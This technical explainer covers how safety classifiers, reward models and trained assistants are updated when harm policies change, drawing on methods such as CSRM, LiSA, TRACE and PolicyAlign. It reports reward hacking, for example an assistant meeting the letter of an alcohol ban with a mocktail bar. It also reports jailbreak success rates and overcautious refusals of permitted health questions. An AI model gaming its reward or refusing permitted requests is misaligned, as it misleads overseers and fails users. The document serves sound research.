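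Unlike CaseLaw, Meta's bank let a single match decide the outcome. A vote would limit the effect of one bad entry but would not protect against several copies of it. Meta's response in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker". When a small number of appeals against a group of entries have succeeded and the success rate is high enough, it suspends the group until someone reviews the entries again. A precedent library could do the same by recording which cases counted toward each removal. This would catch outdated violating cases but not outdated safe ones, which draw no appeals.

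Xiaohongshu also adds cases from its daily moderation decisions, which could feed the system's own mistakes back into the library. Moderators first check a sample of each batch, and the batch qualifies if they agree with at least 95% of the labels. As with the agreement checks on the original dataset, this overall rate can hide errors on the few cases that a new rule affects, so moderators should check those separately.

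*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to limit bad entries. The system, developed at Google, protects AI agents, assistants that can use software tools and private data. It turns users' reports of mistakes into short written rules, and a language model reads the relevant ones before deciding. Where similar reports have different labels, the system adds narrower rules for each label. For example, sharing information with a colleague may be fine for routine coordination but wrong when the information concerns a client's insurance. If no stored rule applies, the original classifier decides alone.

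LiSA uses a broad rule only after enough evidence supports it. If s reports support the rule and c contradict it, the system calculates a cautious estimate of its reliability:

confidence = the δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

Beta is a probability distribution for an unknown rate, in this case the rule's true reliability. With δ at 5%, there is a 95% chance that the true reliability is higher than the rule's confidence score. If no reports contradict the rule, one supporting report gives a confidence of only 0.22, while ten give 0.76. This caution about rules with little evidence helped keep LiSA effective even when 20% of the reports had the wrong label.

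The same caution makes the system slow to respond when a policy changes. A rule with 30 supporting reports has a confidence of 0.91. If the system needs a confidence of 0.7 to use a rule, it will keep using this one after the policy is reversed until seven contradicting reports arrive. Kim and colleagues regularly rebuild the rules from all past reports, but those include reports made under the old policy. A team that knows the date of the change can instead remove the affected reports and rules that day, without waiting for users to report mistakes.

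## Making a reward model follow a changed standard

Editing a policy or relabelling a precedent library can be enough to correct a classifier, because a classifier only has to give each item the right label. A reward model also has to give better answers higher scores, so that the assistant being trained can learn from them. A classifier that applies the current policy accurately can still be bad at scoring answers this way.

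### Why an accurate classifier can be a poor reward

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the assistant writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm then gives each answer i an advantage based on its reward r_i:

advantage = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely. If all the answers get the same reward, none of them differs from the average, so the assistant learns nothing from that prompt.

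An assistant's answers often all get the same reward when the reward is 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe". If the assistant writes eight answers, each with the same independent chance q of being safe, the chance that all eight rewards are equal is q^8 + (1 − q)^8. This is under 1% when q is 0.5, 66% when q is 0.95 and 92% when q is 0.99, so the assistant learns less from such a reward as it becomes safer.

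In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with scores from Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. In some runs the reward was one minus this probability, and in others they rounded that reward to 0 or 1. With rounding, all eight rewards were identical in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% without it.

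Rounding also made it more common for Jev to pass harmful answers with high confidence. Lee and colleagues identified these answers with a second safety model, Qwen3Guard. In the two runs with rounding, they rose from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7% of answers to harmful prompts. They became rarer in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability. When the researchers split the prompts by subject, the rise was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, and a check with a third model did not confirm it there. A standard test of harmful requests would have missed the problem, because the assistants trained with rounded rewards still complied with such requests less often than before training.

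For its graded scores to be useful, a reward model has to be calibrated, like the probes in RCV, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are acceptable. Calibration is not enough, because if 70% of answers were acceptable, a model that scored every answer 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for training. The small differences between scores also have to be right, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and so magnifies even a gap between 0.98 and 0.99.

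According to Jiang and colleagues, existing safety classifiers tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, while safety models that reason at length before judging often give scores that are too flat.

### Reward models that read principles

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (Mu and colleagues, 2024) were an early way to score answers against written requirements. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as using an existing language model to check whether an answer met specific requirements, such as including a brief apology in a refusal. The list was fixed and had only about ten requirements.

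Later reward models can apply principles that were not in their training data. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 150 of them and kept the other 50 for testing. The model takes a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers.

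On the 50 new principles, it put 81.9% of pairs in the right order. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 71.3%, and three conventional reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%. GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 82.5%, but it was one of the four models whose judgements determined the right order.

These principles mostly concern good writing. In a test closer to safety, Yu and colleagues trained an assistant with 2,000 prompts and one written principle, without human comparisons. The principle called for refusing harmful requests gently and suggesting alternatives, while answering harmless ones. The trained assistant still refused most unsafe requests but offered alternatives more often, and it refused slightly fewer safe requests. Because the principle changed the style of the refusals more than it changed which requests were refused, the test is weak evidence about following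 a changed standard of harm.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA made such scoring much faster. Their model reads a principle and a single answer, and the reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No), where "Yes" means that the answer satisfies the principle. This takes less than 0.1 seconds, compared with more than ten seconds for models that reason first. On a test of specific principles, the model was right 91.6% of the time, only about two points better than a conventional reward model trained on similar data. A version that reasoned first scored 83.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models concentrate on whether an answer is correct and neglect qualities such as clarity.

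Reward models can also write their own principles, but this seems to help little. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the models' own principles barely improved their scoring, while a filtered set improved it considerably. The filter kept principles that had led to the known correct scores, which guaranteed some of the improvement. After a rule change, the policy's owner should therefore write the new principle and test its wording on cases with known labels.

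### The Configurable Safety Reward Model

Jiang and colleagues designed the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) specifically for harm standards. It reads a conversation x, the assistant's last answer a and a policy p, which lists categories of harm with a written guideline for each. It then compares the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe" as its next output:

r(x, a, p) = log [P(safe) / P(unsafe)]

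A score of 0 means the two are equally likely, and a score of 2 means "safe" is about seven times as likely. To train an assistant, developers can convert the score back into a probability between 0 and 1.

Jiang and colleagues built CSRM from Llama 3.1 8B, using conversations from existing datasets. They added training examples by changing the policy text while keeping the conversations the same, so they needed no new human labels.

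One method, category augmentation, changes which rules the policy contains. In the earlier example, an assistant suggests grounding exercises to a user with severe anxiety. A language model invents one category that this answer violates, such as a ban on suggesting coping techniques, and one that it respects, such as a ban on recommending doses of medication. A program then removes some of the original categories at random and may add one or both of the invented ones. The label is "unsafe" if the resulting policy contains any category that the answer violates, and "safe" otherwise. Llama Guard's training also removed categories, but removal can only change a label from unsafe to safe, while adding invented categories can also change it from safe to unsafe.

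The other method, strictness augmentation, changes how much each rule forbids:

1. A language model divides a category into types of violation and sorts them by severity. Under violence, for example, one type is severed body parts.
2. It writes a series of guidelines, starting with one that bans only the most severe type and adding one more type each time.
3. A classifier applies a supposedly strict guideline and a more lenient one to the same violating conversations.
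4. Jiang and colleagues keep the pair of guidelines only if it passes a strictness test.

Suppose the classifier flags n conversations under the lenient guideline and k of those under the strict one. If the strict guideline bans everything the lenient one bans, k should be almost equal to n. A pair of guidelines passes if the lower 95% confidence bound on k/n is above 0.95. This requires n to be at least 59 if k = n, or at least 93 if k = n − 1.

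A pair of guidelines can pass this test even if the classifier ignores them, because it would flag the same conversations under both, and the pair would pass if it flagged enough. Passing therefore shows that the "strict" guideline is at least as strict as the other, but not that it is stricter. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the surviving pairs by hand and found that 85% had the intended order.

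CSRM learns from two losses at once. The classification loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The reward loss compares the scores of the same answer under a lenient and a strict policy:

−log σ(r(x, a, p_lenient) − r(x, a, p_strict) − m)

With m = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry loss that ordinary reward models use. The published formula swaps the strict and lenient scores, which would teach the model that an answer is safer under a stricter rule. This is almost certainly a misprint, because CSRM's scores rise sharply when a policy permits something.

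The margin m is the desired gap between the two scores, as in PolicyShiftGuard's training. With a margin of 1, a two-point gap gives a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.13. In experiments with a smaller model, F1 on CoSApien, a test with unfamiliar policies, fell from 0.890 with no margin to 0.842 with a margin of 0.5 and 0.757 with a margin of 1. The strictness test shows only which of two guidelines is stricter, so a fixed margin can require a larger score gap than the texts justify. The main version of CSRM uses no margin.

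### Results on unfamiliar policies

CoSApien contains 200 requests, with policies for organisations such as a game developer and a publisher for Arab readers. Jiang and colleagues had a model with few safeguards answer the requests, then tested whether CSRM could recognise the answers that broke the policy. DynaBench has 543 conversations and much longer custom policies. The calibration error in the table is roughly the average gap between a model's scores and the actual share of acceptable answers.

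| Model | F1 on CoSApien | F1 on DynaBench | Calibration error on CoSApien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.840 | 0.131 | 0.169 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.869 | 0.382 | 0.156 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 0.859 | 0.664 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before CSRM training | 0.814 | 0.734 | 0.169 |
| CSRM without category augmentation | 0.815 | 0.692 | 0.123 |
| CSRM | 0.946 | 0.758 | 0.076 |

CSRM's large lead over Llama Guard 3 on DynaBench comes mostly from its starting model, which already scored 0.734. On CoSApien, the starting model ranked answers nearly as well as CSRM, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.973 compared with 0.987. Its F1 was lower largely because it labeled too many answers unsafe. Much of CSRM's gain on CoSApien therefore came from setting its scores at the right level, which a reward also requires.

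DynaBench's policies were too long for CSRM, so a keyword search first narrowed them to the 20 most relevant rules for each conversation. Jiang and colleagues took some of the other models' results from an earlier paper, so the results are not fully comparable.

CSRM was less reliable at distinguishing degrees of strictness. It scored the same answer higher under a lenient guideline than under a strict one in 78.2% of pairs from one dataset and 64.8% from another, where chance would be 50%. The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so CSRM could do worse with a human editor's wording.

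### Training an assistant with the scores

To train an assistant, Jiang and colleagues multiplied CSRM's safety score by a score from a separate model of helpfulness:

reward = R(x, a, p) × H(x, a)

An answer therefore needs good scores for both safety (R) and helpfulness (H). The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on CoSApien's policies, with 1,024 prompts for each. They say four of these policies were held out from CSRM's training, but their results list five.

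They used the reward in two ways. In reward distillation, the assistant first writes 100 answers to each prompt, and a program randomly pairs the five with the highest rewards with the five with the lowest. The loss for each pair is

(log [reward of better answer / reward of worse answer] − βΔ)²

Here β is a constant, and Δ is the change in the better answer's log-probability during training minus the change in the worse answer's. The gap between the rewards therefore determines how strongly the assistant should prefer the better answer. In the other method, REINFORCE++, the assistant keeps writing new answers during training, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average for the whole batch.

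The table averages the results over all five policies. The combined score rewards answers that are both safe and helpful.

| Source of the safety score | Method | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Distillation | 0.70 | 4.83 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | 0.87 | 4.12 | 3.51 |
| CSRM | Distillation | 0.88 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 | REINFORCE++ | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
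| Llama 3.1 8B | REINFORCE++ | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| CSRM | REINFORCE++ | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

CSRM had the best combined score for every policy with both methods. With REINFORCE++, however, the assistant it produced was less safe than the one Llama 3.1 8B produced on all five policies, and its higher combined score came from helpfulness. That may suit a company whose assistant refuses too much, but not one that has just tightened its rules. A team can give the safety score more weight. Jiang and colleagues varied this weight on one policy, and CSRM did better than the alternatives at every setting they tried.

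### Deleting a rule does not withdraw it

When a company withdraws a rule, the obvious edit is to delete it from the policy. Jiang and colleagues tested whether CSRM would then accept what the rule had forbidden. They used answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers that people had labelled by type of harm, and chose answers that violated a single category. CSRM judged these answers under three versions of the policy:

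| Policy | Share of the answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Contains the rule | 84.3% |
| Rule deleted | 71.8% |
| Rule replaced by an explicit permission | 13.5% |

CSRM flagged 84.3% of these answers under the original policy, 71.8% after the rule was deleted and 13.5% after it was replaced with a permission. If the answers broke no other rule, deleting the rule would correct about 15% of the outdated verdicts, and replacing it would correct about 84%. In other categories, the share of answers flagged changed by only two percentage points after the deletion and four after the replacement.

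The most likely explanation is that the old standard persists in the model's weights. Llama 3.1 had already learned common ideas of harm before CSRM was trained on about 330,000 BeaverTails examples with categories like these. When a rule is deleted, nothing in the remaining text contradicts what the model has learned. Jiang and colleagues also attribute the result to a remaining bias towards common safety norms.

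Training CSRM with category augmentation should have reduced this bias, because the correct label is "safe" whenever the policy no longer contains any category that the answer violates. CSRM still flagged most answers when the rule they violated was missing from the policy.

Some of the remaining flags may be correct, because an answer labelled only as violent might also break a rule that is still in place, such as one on terrorism. The explicit permission does not show whether that rule or the learned bias caused a flag, because it could override both. A cleaner test would remove every category that could plausibly apply. Any answers that CSRM still flagged would then show the effect of its weights.

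In both cases the new text has to state what is now allowed. Suppose a company's policy had said, "The assistant must not suggest that COVID-19 is man-made." After a reversal like Meta's in May 2021, deleting that sentence might leave many answers with low scores. A better edit would replace it with "Allowed: answers that discuss a laboratory origin as an open question." The probe removed whole categories, so deleting a rule about one claim could have a larger or smaller effect.

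Deleting a rule might be enough if it existed only in the policy text. For example, the publisher in CoSApien forbids any mention of pork. A general-purpose model has presumably never learned that pork recipes are harmful, so deleting that rule should remove most of its effect. A team can check by scoring the same answers under the old policy, the policy without the rule and the policy with an explicit permission.

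The old ban also has to go when the permission is added. Jiang and colleagues tested policies that contained both, again using answers that violated a single category:

| Category | Answers | Unsafe with ban only | Unsafe with permission only | Unsafe with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 categories | 599 | 91% | 2% | 27% |
| Violence | 166 | 95% | 1% | 32% |
| Privacy | 68 | 96% | 0% | 9% |
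| Financial crime | 35 | 94% | 3% | 83% |
| Misinformation | 16 | 63% | 0% | 13% |

CSRM tended to follow the permission over the ban, but how strongly it did so varied greatly. A permission for financial crime, for example, had little effect while the ban remained. Adding a ban and overlooking an old permission elsewhere in the policy is more dangerous than the opposite mistake, because CSRM might then flag only about a quarter of the violations.

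The misinformation result also matters for health rules, although 16 answers are too few for a precise rate. When the policy banned these answers, CSRM flagged only ten of them, and the average score across all 16 stayed on the "safe" side. Clearer wording may not help if the model lacks the relevant facts.

A learned bias can keep the assistant behaving wrongly. In the anxiety example, suppose the constructive answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and a refusal scores 0.2. The refusal is safe under any policy, so its safety score is 0.98 and its reward is about 0.20. If deleting the old rule leaves the constructive answer's safety score at 0.2, its reward is only 0.16, and training continues to favour refusal. If an explicit permission raises the constructive answer's safety score to 0.97, its reward becomes 0.78.

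A policy can permit a claim without endorsing it. For example, in most countries Meta stopped removing the claim that vaccines cause magnetism. If a new policy permits that claim, R may be high both for an answer that repeats it and for one that corrects it. The helpfulness model then has to reward accuracy, or training will not favor the correction.

### When the judge itself changes

The scores can also change while the policy stays the same, because vendors release new versions of their models. Lee and colleagues propose a procedure for checking a judge such as Jev before using its scores in training again.

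In some of their training runs, Lee and colleagues sent Jev's verdicts to a stronger model when Jev's confidence was below a threshold. If Jev's probability of harm is p, its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. They chose the lowest threshold at which verdicts at or above it were at least 95% accurate on 100 answers with human labels. For version 1.13.0, this was 0.93.

When the vendor releases a new version, the team works through three steps:

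1. It scores its stored, human-labelled answers again and compares the new errors with the old ones.
2. It checks whether the existing threshold still gives 95% accuracy. If it does, the team keeps the threshold, and if not, it chooses a new one.
3. It trains an assistant with the new version and measures whether the harm that the judge confidently passes increases or decreases.

If the team switches to a different judge, it also has to choose the question and threshold again and have people audit answers from late in training.

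Lee and colleagues applied this to one update, from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0. Scoring all 4,324 stored answers cost $0.14. The two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of the answers in each dataset, and the confident verdicts were 97.3% accurate at the old threshold, so they kept that threshold. Choosing a new one would have lowered it to 0.86 because of only one or two answers. With 100 answers, an accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of at least four points, so adjusting the threshold for every small change would mostly be a response to noise.

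If the harm standard has also changed, the team should relabel the 100 answers first. Otherwise, the old threshold could pass the check because the judge still applies the old rule. The team should probably also treat a reworded question as a new judge, since the threshold was chosen for the old wording.

A judge that passes the check can still have serious weaknesses. In one test, version 1.13.0 confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers, and version 1.14.0 passed 29. Stronger models were little help with such errors. Of ten answers that Jev had confidently passed during training but people judged harmful, two frontier models each caught only one. The boundary was also unclear to people, as the two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.21).

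An assistant in training may learn to exploit errors like these, which is called reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues did not specifically study reward hacking for CSRM, but they acknowledge that a reward based on written rules leaves room for answers that give users what they want without literally breaking the rules.

In one example from Jiang and colleagues, an Arab publisher's policy rules out alcohol and places that serve it. Asked for a story about teenagers having fun in a bar, the assistant trained with CSRM set the story in a bar that served only juice and mocktails. Jiang and colleagues present this as the best of three answers, but a strict reader of the policy might reject it.

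A team could look for such answers with the method Lee and colleagues used for Jev, which counts the harmful answers that the reward model confidently passes as training goes on. A second model identifies the harmful answers, and it would have to apply the new standard too. Its count can be far too high even when the standard hasn't changed. When people checked 60 answers from late in training that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had marked as unsafe or controversial, they judged only 13.3% of them harmful.

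## Correcting an assistant trained on the old standard

An assistant doesn't use its reward model after training, so correcting the reward model's scores doesn't change how the assistant behaves. Developers have to train the assistant further or override its old behaviour with instructions.

### What the old reward leaves behind

Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether a vaccine could have caused their son's myocarditis. The assistant has two possible answers:

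- Answer A: "I can't discuss vaccine side effects. Please ask a doctor."
- Answer B: "It's a rare side effect, seen mostly in teenage boys and young men. His doctor can check whether it fits his case."

The old standard forbids linking vaccines to heart problems, so the reward model scores response A two points higher than response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means A is preferred with probability 0.88. The new standard requires accurate information about recognised side effects. A corrected reward model scores B two points higher, which lowers the probability that A is preferred to 0.12.

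The assistant's own odds of giving each answer depend on its training. In an idealised version of reward training, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model,

new odds of A over B = starting odds × e^(reward gap / β)

If the assistant starts out equally likely to refuse or comply and β is 0.5, a reward gap of 2 in favor of refusing multiplies the odds of refusal by e^4, or about 55, so the assistant refuses 98% of the time. If developers then correct the reward model, the assistant will still refuse at the same rate.

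Retraining with the corrected scores may not be enough. If the penalty now keeps the assistant close to its current behaviour, the new gap in scores divides the odds of a refusal by 55, which only makes them even, so half of the parents still get a refusal. To reach 98% for answer B, developers would need to double the gap, halve the penalty or start from a model that never learned the old rule. Real assistants choose among far more than two answers, but realignment still has to undo the old training before it can establish the new behaviour.

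### Sorting the old comparisons

Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, realign an assistant by reusing the comparisons that originally trained it. They first posted the method in November 2025 and have since revised it. (Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use the same name for a different method, which restores safety that an assistant has lost through users' fine-tuning.)

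A stronger model, GPT-4o, reads the new policy and checks both answers in each old pair. The results determine what happens to the pair:

| Answer preferred under the old policy | Answer rejected under the old policy | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the new policy | Complies | Invert: prefer the other answer |
| Violates the new policy | Violates | Punish: make both answers less likely |
| Complies with the new policy | Complies or violates | Retain |

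The punish category prevents the common mistake of reversing an old preference when the new policy forbids both answers. For example, suppose a new policy forbids discussing homeopathy, and one old answer recommends a remedy while the other describes it neutrally. Reversing the preference would still teach the assistant to give a forbidden answer.

The retain category causes trouble when a rule is relaxed, because a refusal rarely violates the new policy. If that policy only permits information about side effects, answers A and B both comply and the pair goes into "retain". Sen Sharma and colleagues do this deliberately, since such a policy ranks neither answer above the other. But training then keeps the assistant close to its old behaviour on that question, which was to refuse.

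The pair moves into "invert" only if the policy makes the refusal a violation, for example with "The assistant must answer questions about recognised side effects." The Configurable Safety Reward Model needed an explicit permission after a rule was withdrawn, but even a permission may be too weak here. The new policy in one TRACE experiment requires constructive alternatives on sensitive topics, which may be why some bare refusals disappeared.

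### Weighting the conflicts and updating the assistant

TRACE next estimates which of the inverted and punished pairs will help most. It builds a reference batch of up to 100 pairs that follow the new policy and calculates the gradient g_J of the loss on that batch. It then calculates the gradient g_i for each conflicting pair. The pair's weight is the dot product of the two:

w_i = g_J · g_i

A positive weight means that a small training step on this pair should also reduce the loss on the reference batch. TRACE sets negative weights to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, g_J is (2, 1), and three pairs have gradients (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their dot products with g_J are 3, 1 and −1, so their final weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

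The reference batch is imperfect. Punished pairs have no acceptable answer, so TRACE takes a compliant answer at random from elsewhere in the data, usually one written for a different question.

Training then combines three losses. Let p(y) be the probability that the assistant being trained gives answer y, p_old(y) the probability before realignment, and c(y) = log[p(y)/p_old(y)] the change. For an inverted pair, where y_w is the old winner and y_l the old loser, the loss is

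−log σ(β[c(y_l) − c(y_w)])

For a punished pair it is

−log σ(−βc(y_w)) − log σ(−βc(y_l))

which falls as both answers become less likely. This tells the assistant what to avoid but not what to write. GPT-4o can therefore supply a compliant answer, and the assistant learns to prefer it to the old winner.

For retained pairs, the loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new assistants, a measure of how far their output probabilities differ. The total is

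weighted inversion loss + weighted punishment loss + α × KL divergence

The suggested settings in the published code are β = 0.3 and α = 0.1. By default, the code trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The inversion loss measures how much the assistant has changed, so it can fall a long way before the assistant's behavior is corrected. In the myocarditis example, the loss starts at 0.69 and has already fallen to 0.26 when the assistant still refuses half the time. Developers need to read the assistant's answers as well as watch the loss.

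### What TRACE achieved

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested the method on the small open models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 20,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with 19 categories of harm, and wrote a new policy that ranks the categories and adds exceptions for contexts such as education and therapy.

They also built a synthetic test, SynthValueBench, from 30,000 of the dataset's prompts. Its new policy keeps the old rules on financial crime and intellectual property, relaxes a politeness requirement to permit harsh criticism, and extends a ban on medical advice to any discussion of alternative medicine.

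After TRACE realigned the Llama model using all 20,000 pairs, GPT-4o classified 70.7% of the model's answers as complying with the new PKU-SafeRLHF policy. Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) with GPT-4o's labels reached 52.2%, compared with 55.9% for TRACE using only 5,000 pairs. Removing sorting from TRACE reduced compliance the most, from 70.7% to 58.1%, while removing the impact weights reduced it to 62.8%.

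The best comparison for TRACE is DPO-Gold, which retrains the model on a fully relabelled set of comparisons. In a test of labelling errors, 73.8% of DPO-Gold's answers followed the new policy when the labels were clean, compared with 70.2% for TRACE and 55.8% for U2A, an earlier method that only suppresses unwanted answers. TRACE therefore closed 80% of the gap between U2A and retraining, but even retraining left more than a quarter of answers breaking the new policy. The code's documentation doesn't explain why DPO-Gold did so much better than the other DPO baseline, which also used GPT-4o's labels. TRACE's lead over that other baseline may partly reflect the baseline's weakness.

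On PKU-SafeRLHF, people preferred TRACE's answers to U2A's in 81.8% of comparisons. The project page wrongly describes this win rate as closing 81.8% of the gap to retraining. The first version of the paper reports that people preferred the retrained model's answers to TRACE's in 68.2% of comparisons. That version also describes the experiment inconsistently. It says that TRACE moved models from the new policy back to the old one, but that annotators chose the answers that best followed the new policy.

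The published examples show refusals turning into answers. In one, a user with an alcoholic father asks for research on how parents' drinking affects children's self-esteem. The old assistant declines because the information "could be harmful", while the realigned one summarises the research and suggests where to find support.

Other examples contain odd traces of the policy. An answer about civil disobedience includes "(S15)", the policy's code for social disruption, and one about hacking labels its caveats R1 to R4. The assistant probably learned these from corrections that GPT-4o wrote when given the policy.

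### When the stronger model misreads the policy

GPT-4o sorts the pairs, relabels the data for the retraining baseline and scores the final answers. To test how far TRACE depends on it, Sen Sharma and colleagues deliberately flipped some of its labels:

| Labels flipped | U2A | TRACE | DPO-Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 55.3% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| 20% | 54.7% | 61.5% | 62.4% |

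TRACE handles scattered mistakes fairly well, but a misread clause produces errors that are all in the same direction. Suppose GPT-4o misreads a clause that decides 10% of the test questions, and the assistant follows GPT-4o's reading 70% of the time on every clause. GPT-4o would measure compliance at 70% both on that clause and overall, but the true figures would be 30% and 66%. Retraining on the same labels would teach the same mistake, so comparing TRACE with DPO-Gold would not reveal it.

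The human comparisons are a partial check, because the annotators judged the answers themselves. But they chose the best of three answers, and all three could have broken the same clause. A better check would be to have experts sort a sample of the old pairs affected by each changed clause before training, and then to compare their decisions with GPT-4o's.

TRACE also needs the original comparisons, which a company that has adapted someone else's model may not have. And if none of the old prompts concerns a newly recognised harm, such as requests to undress someone in a photograph, GPT-4o has no relevant comparisons to sort.

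### Training from the policy itself

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, avoid both requirements by generating new prompts from the policy. Their method, developed mainly at Alibaba, needs no labelled answers. It works in four steps:

1. A strong model such as GPT-5.4 reads the policy and writes requests that would lead an assistant to violate it.
2. The assistant answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without.
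3. A filter keeps the requests for which the policy changes the assistant's behaviour most.
4. The assistant trains on these requests without seeing the policy, and learns to answer as it would if it had seen it.

The filter uses a sensitivity score. If y_S is the answer without the policy and y_T the answer with it, then

s = average log-probability of y_S − average log-probability of y_T

Both averages are per token and use the probabilities the assistant assigns without the policy. If the assistant's usual answer averages −0.4 and its policy-guided answer averages −2.1, the score is 1.7, which means the assistant would be unlikely to give the guided answer without the policy. If the averages are −0.5 and −0.6, the score is only 0.1, and the assistant would learn little from the request.

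In the last step, the assistant without the policy is the student and a copy with the policy is the teacher. The student writes an answer, and training compares the two models' probabilities for each next token. The loss is again a KL divergence, this time from the student to the teacher, which heavily penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

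A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on filtered requests resisted 87.6% of attacks in WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. With the same amount of training on randomly chosen requests, it resisted 74.1%.

However, a low score can mean either that the assistant already complies without the policy or that it ignores the policy even when it reads it. If the assistant still refuses to discuss myocarditis with the new policy in its prompt, its answers with and without the policy will be nearly identical, and the filter will discard a question whose answer needs correcting. Before training, a team should read the teacher's answers to questions that the rule change affects.

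Wu and colleagues generated only violating requests and did not test a withdrawn or reversed rule. To relax a rule, a team would have to generate questions that the assistant should now answer.

### Compared with a system prompt

The simplest alternative is to put the new policy in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that the assistant reads before each conversation. Wu and colleagues compared this with several kinds of training, using a general safety policy based on guidance from the US standards agency NIST. These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model:

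| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded | Safe requests fully answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the system prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| Fine-tuning on generated safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| Training with a reward model that reads the policy | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

The first column averages four tests, and the second covers safe requests that look dangerous. PolicyAlign was only slightly safer than training with a policy-conditioned reward model, but it refused fewer safe requests. It still failed to fully answer 11.2% of safe requests, twice the original model's 5.6%.

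The system prompt worked better on a larger model. On a model with 14 billion parameters, it reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 23.9% to 7.5%, while PolicyAlign reduced it to 3.0%. A much larger commercial assistant might follow a system prompt better still, but Wu and colleagues didn't test any larger models.

These tests mostly reinforced a standard the models already followed. Before the update, the seven-billion-parameter model complied with only 2.2% of the plainly harmful requests in one test and 0.6% in another, and most of the improvement came from complying less often with disguised ones. Qwen3Guard, the model that judged these answers, also applies its own definition of harm. The results are therefore little evidence of how well PolicyAlign would teach a rule that contradicts the old one.

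Tests with more specialised policies come a little closer. On a medical benchmark, PolicyAlign reduced average harmfulness from 1.75 to 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5. Accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3%, compared with 46.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Developers can add or remove a system prompt in minutes, whereas training took about 10 hours on one data-centre graphics processor for the seven-billion-parameter model and 16 hours for the larger one. Training was still cheap, at $20 to $32 assuming a rate of $2 an hour, before the cost of generating requests and testing the result.

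Old training can also make a system prompt ineffective. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) examined AI advice on decisions that involve competing values. In 10 of 20 scenarios, a Llama model that had not been trained to follow instructions and values favoured the option that such training encourages. The trained version favoured that option in 19. In 59 of 60 conditions that tried to shift Claude's recommendation, none of 50 sampled answers chose the other option. These decisions were not about rules on harm, but a refusal learned under the old standard could be similarly hard to change with a new instruction.

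### Compared with full retraining

Retraining on a complete set of new labels gave the best results in the TRACE experiments, especially against users who tried to get around the policy. When an attacker wrapped a harmful request in a fictional story, the attack succeeded 11.3% of the time against the retrained models and 27.3% against those updated with TRACE. When the attacker told the assistant not to refuse, the rates were 12.8% and 19.7%.

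Labelling takes the most work. PKU-SafeRLHF has more than 70,000 comparisons, and people would have to judge all of them again. TRACE needs new answers only for punished pairs, and a language model can write those. Sen Sharma and colleagues did not have people check the corrections, so TRACE avoids some of the work by accepting more risk.

It is less clear whether retraining damages other abilities. DPO-Gold kept its scores on four general tests almost unchanged. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four models and found that DPO was the best at restoring safety but made the models less useful. However, that study repaired models that researchers had deliberately made unsafe, and such repairs may require larger changes than a new policy does.

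### Forgetting rules that still apply

An update can also weaken rules that nobody meant to change. In their survey of continual learning, Chen and colleagues distinguish two problems. In alignment forgetting, an assistant stops following a rule that still applies. In alignment conflict, two rules require incompatible behaviour and someone has to decide which takes priority. Most existing methods deal only with forgetting, and Chen and colleagues consider alignment the least studied stage of continual learning. They also found no dedicated benchmark for updates in which norms conflict.

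The survey measures forgetting on each task as

forgetting = best earlier score − final score

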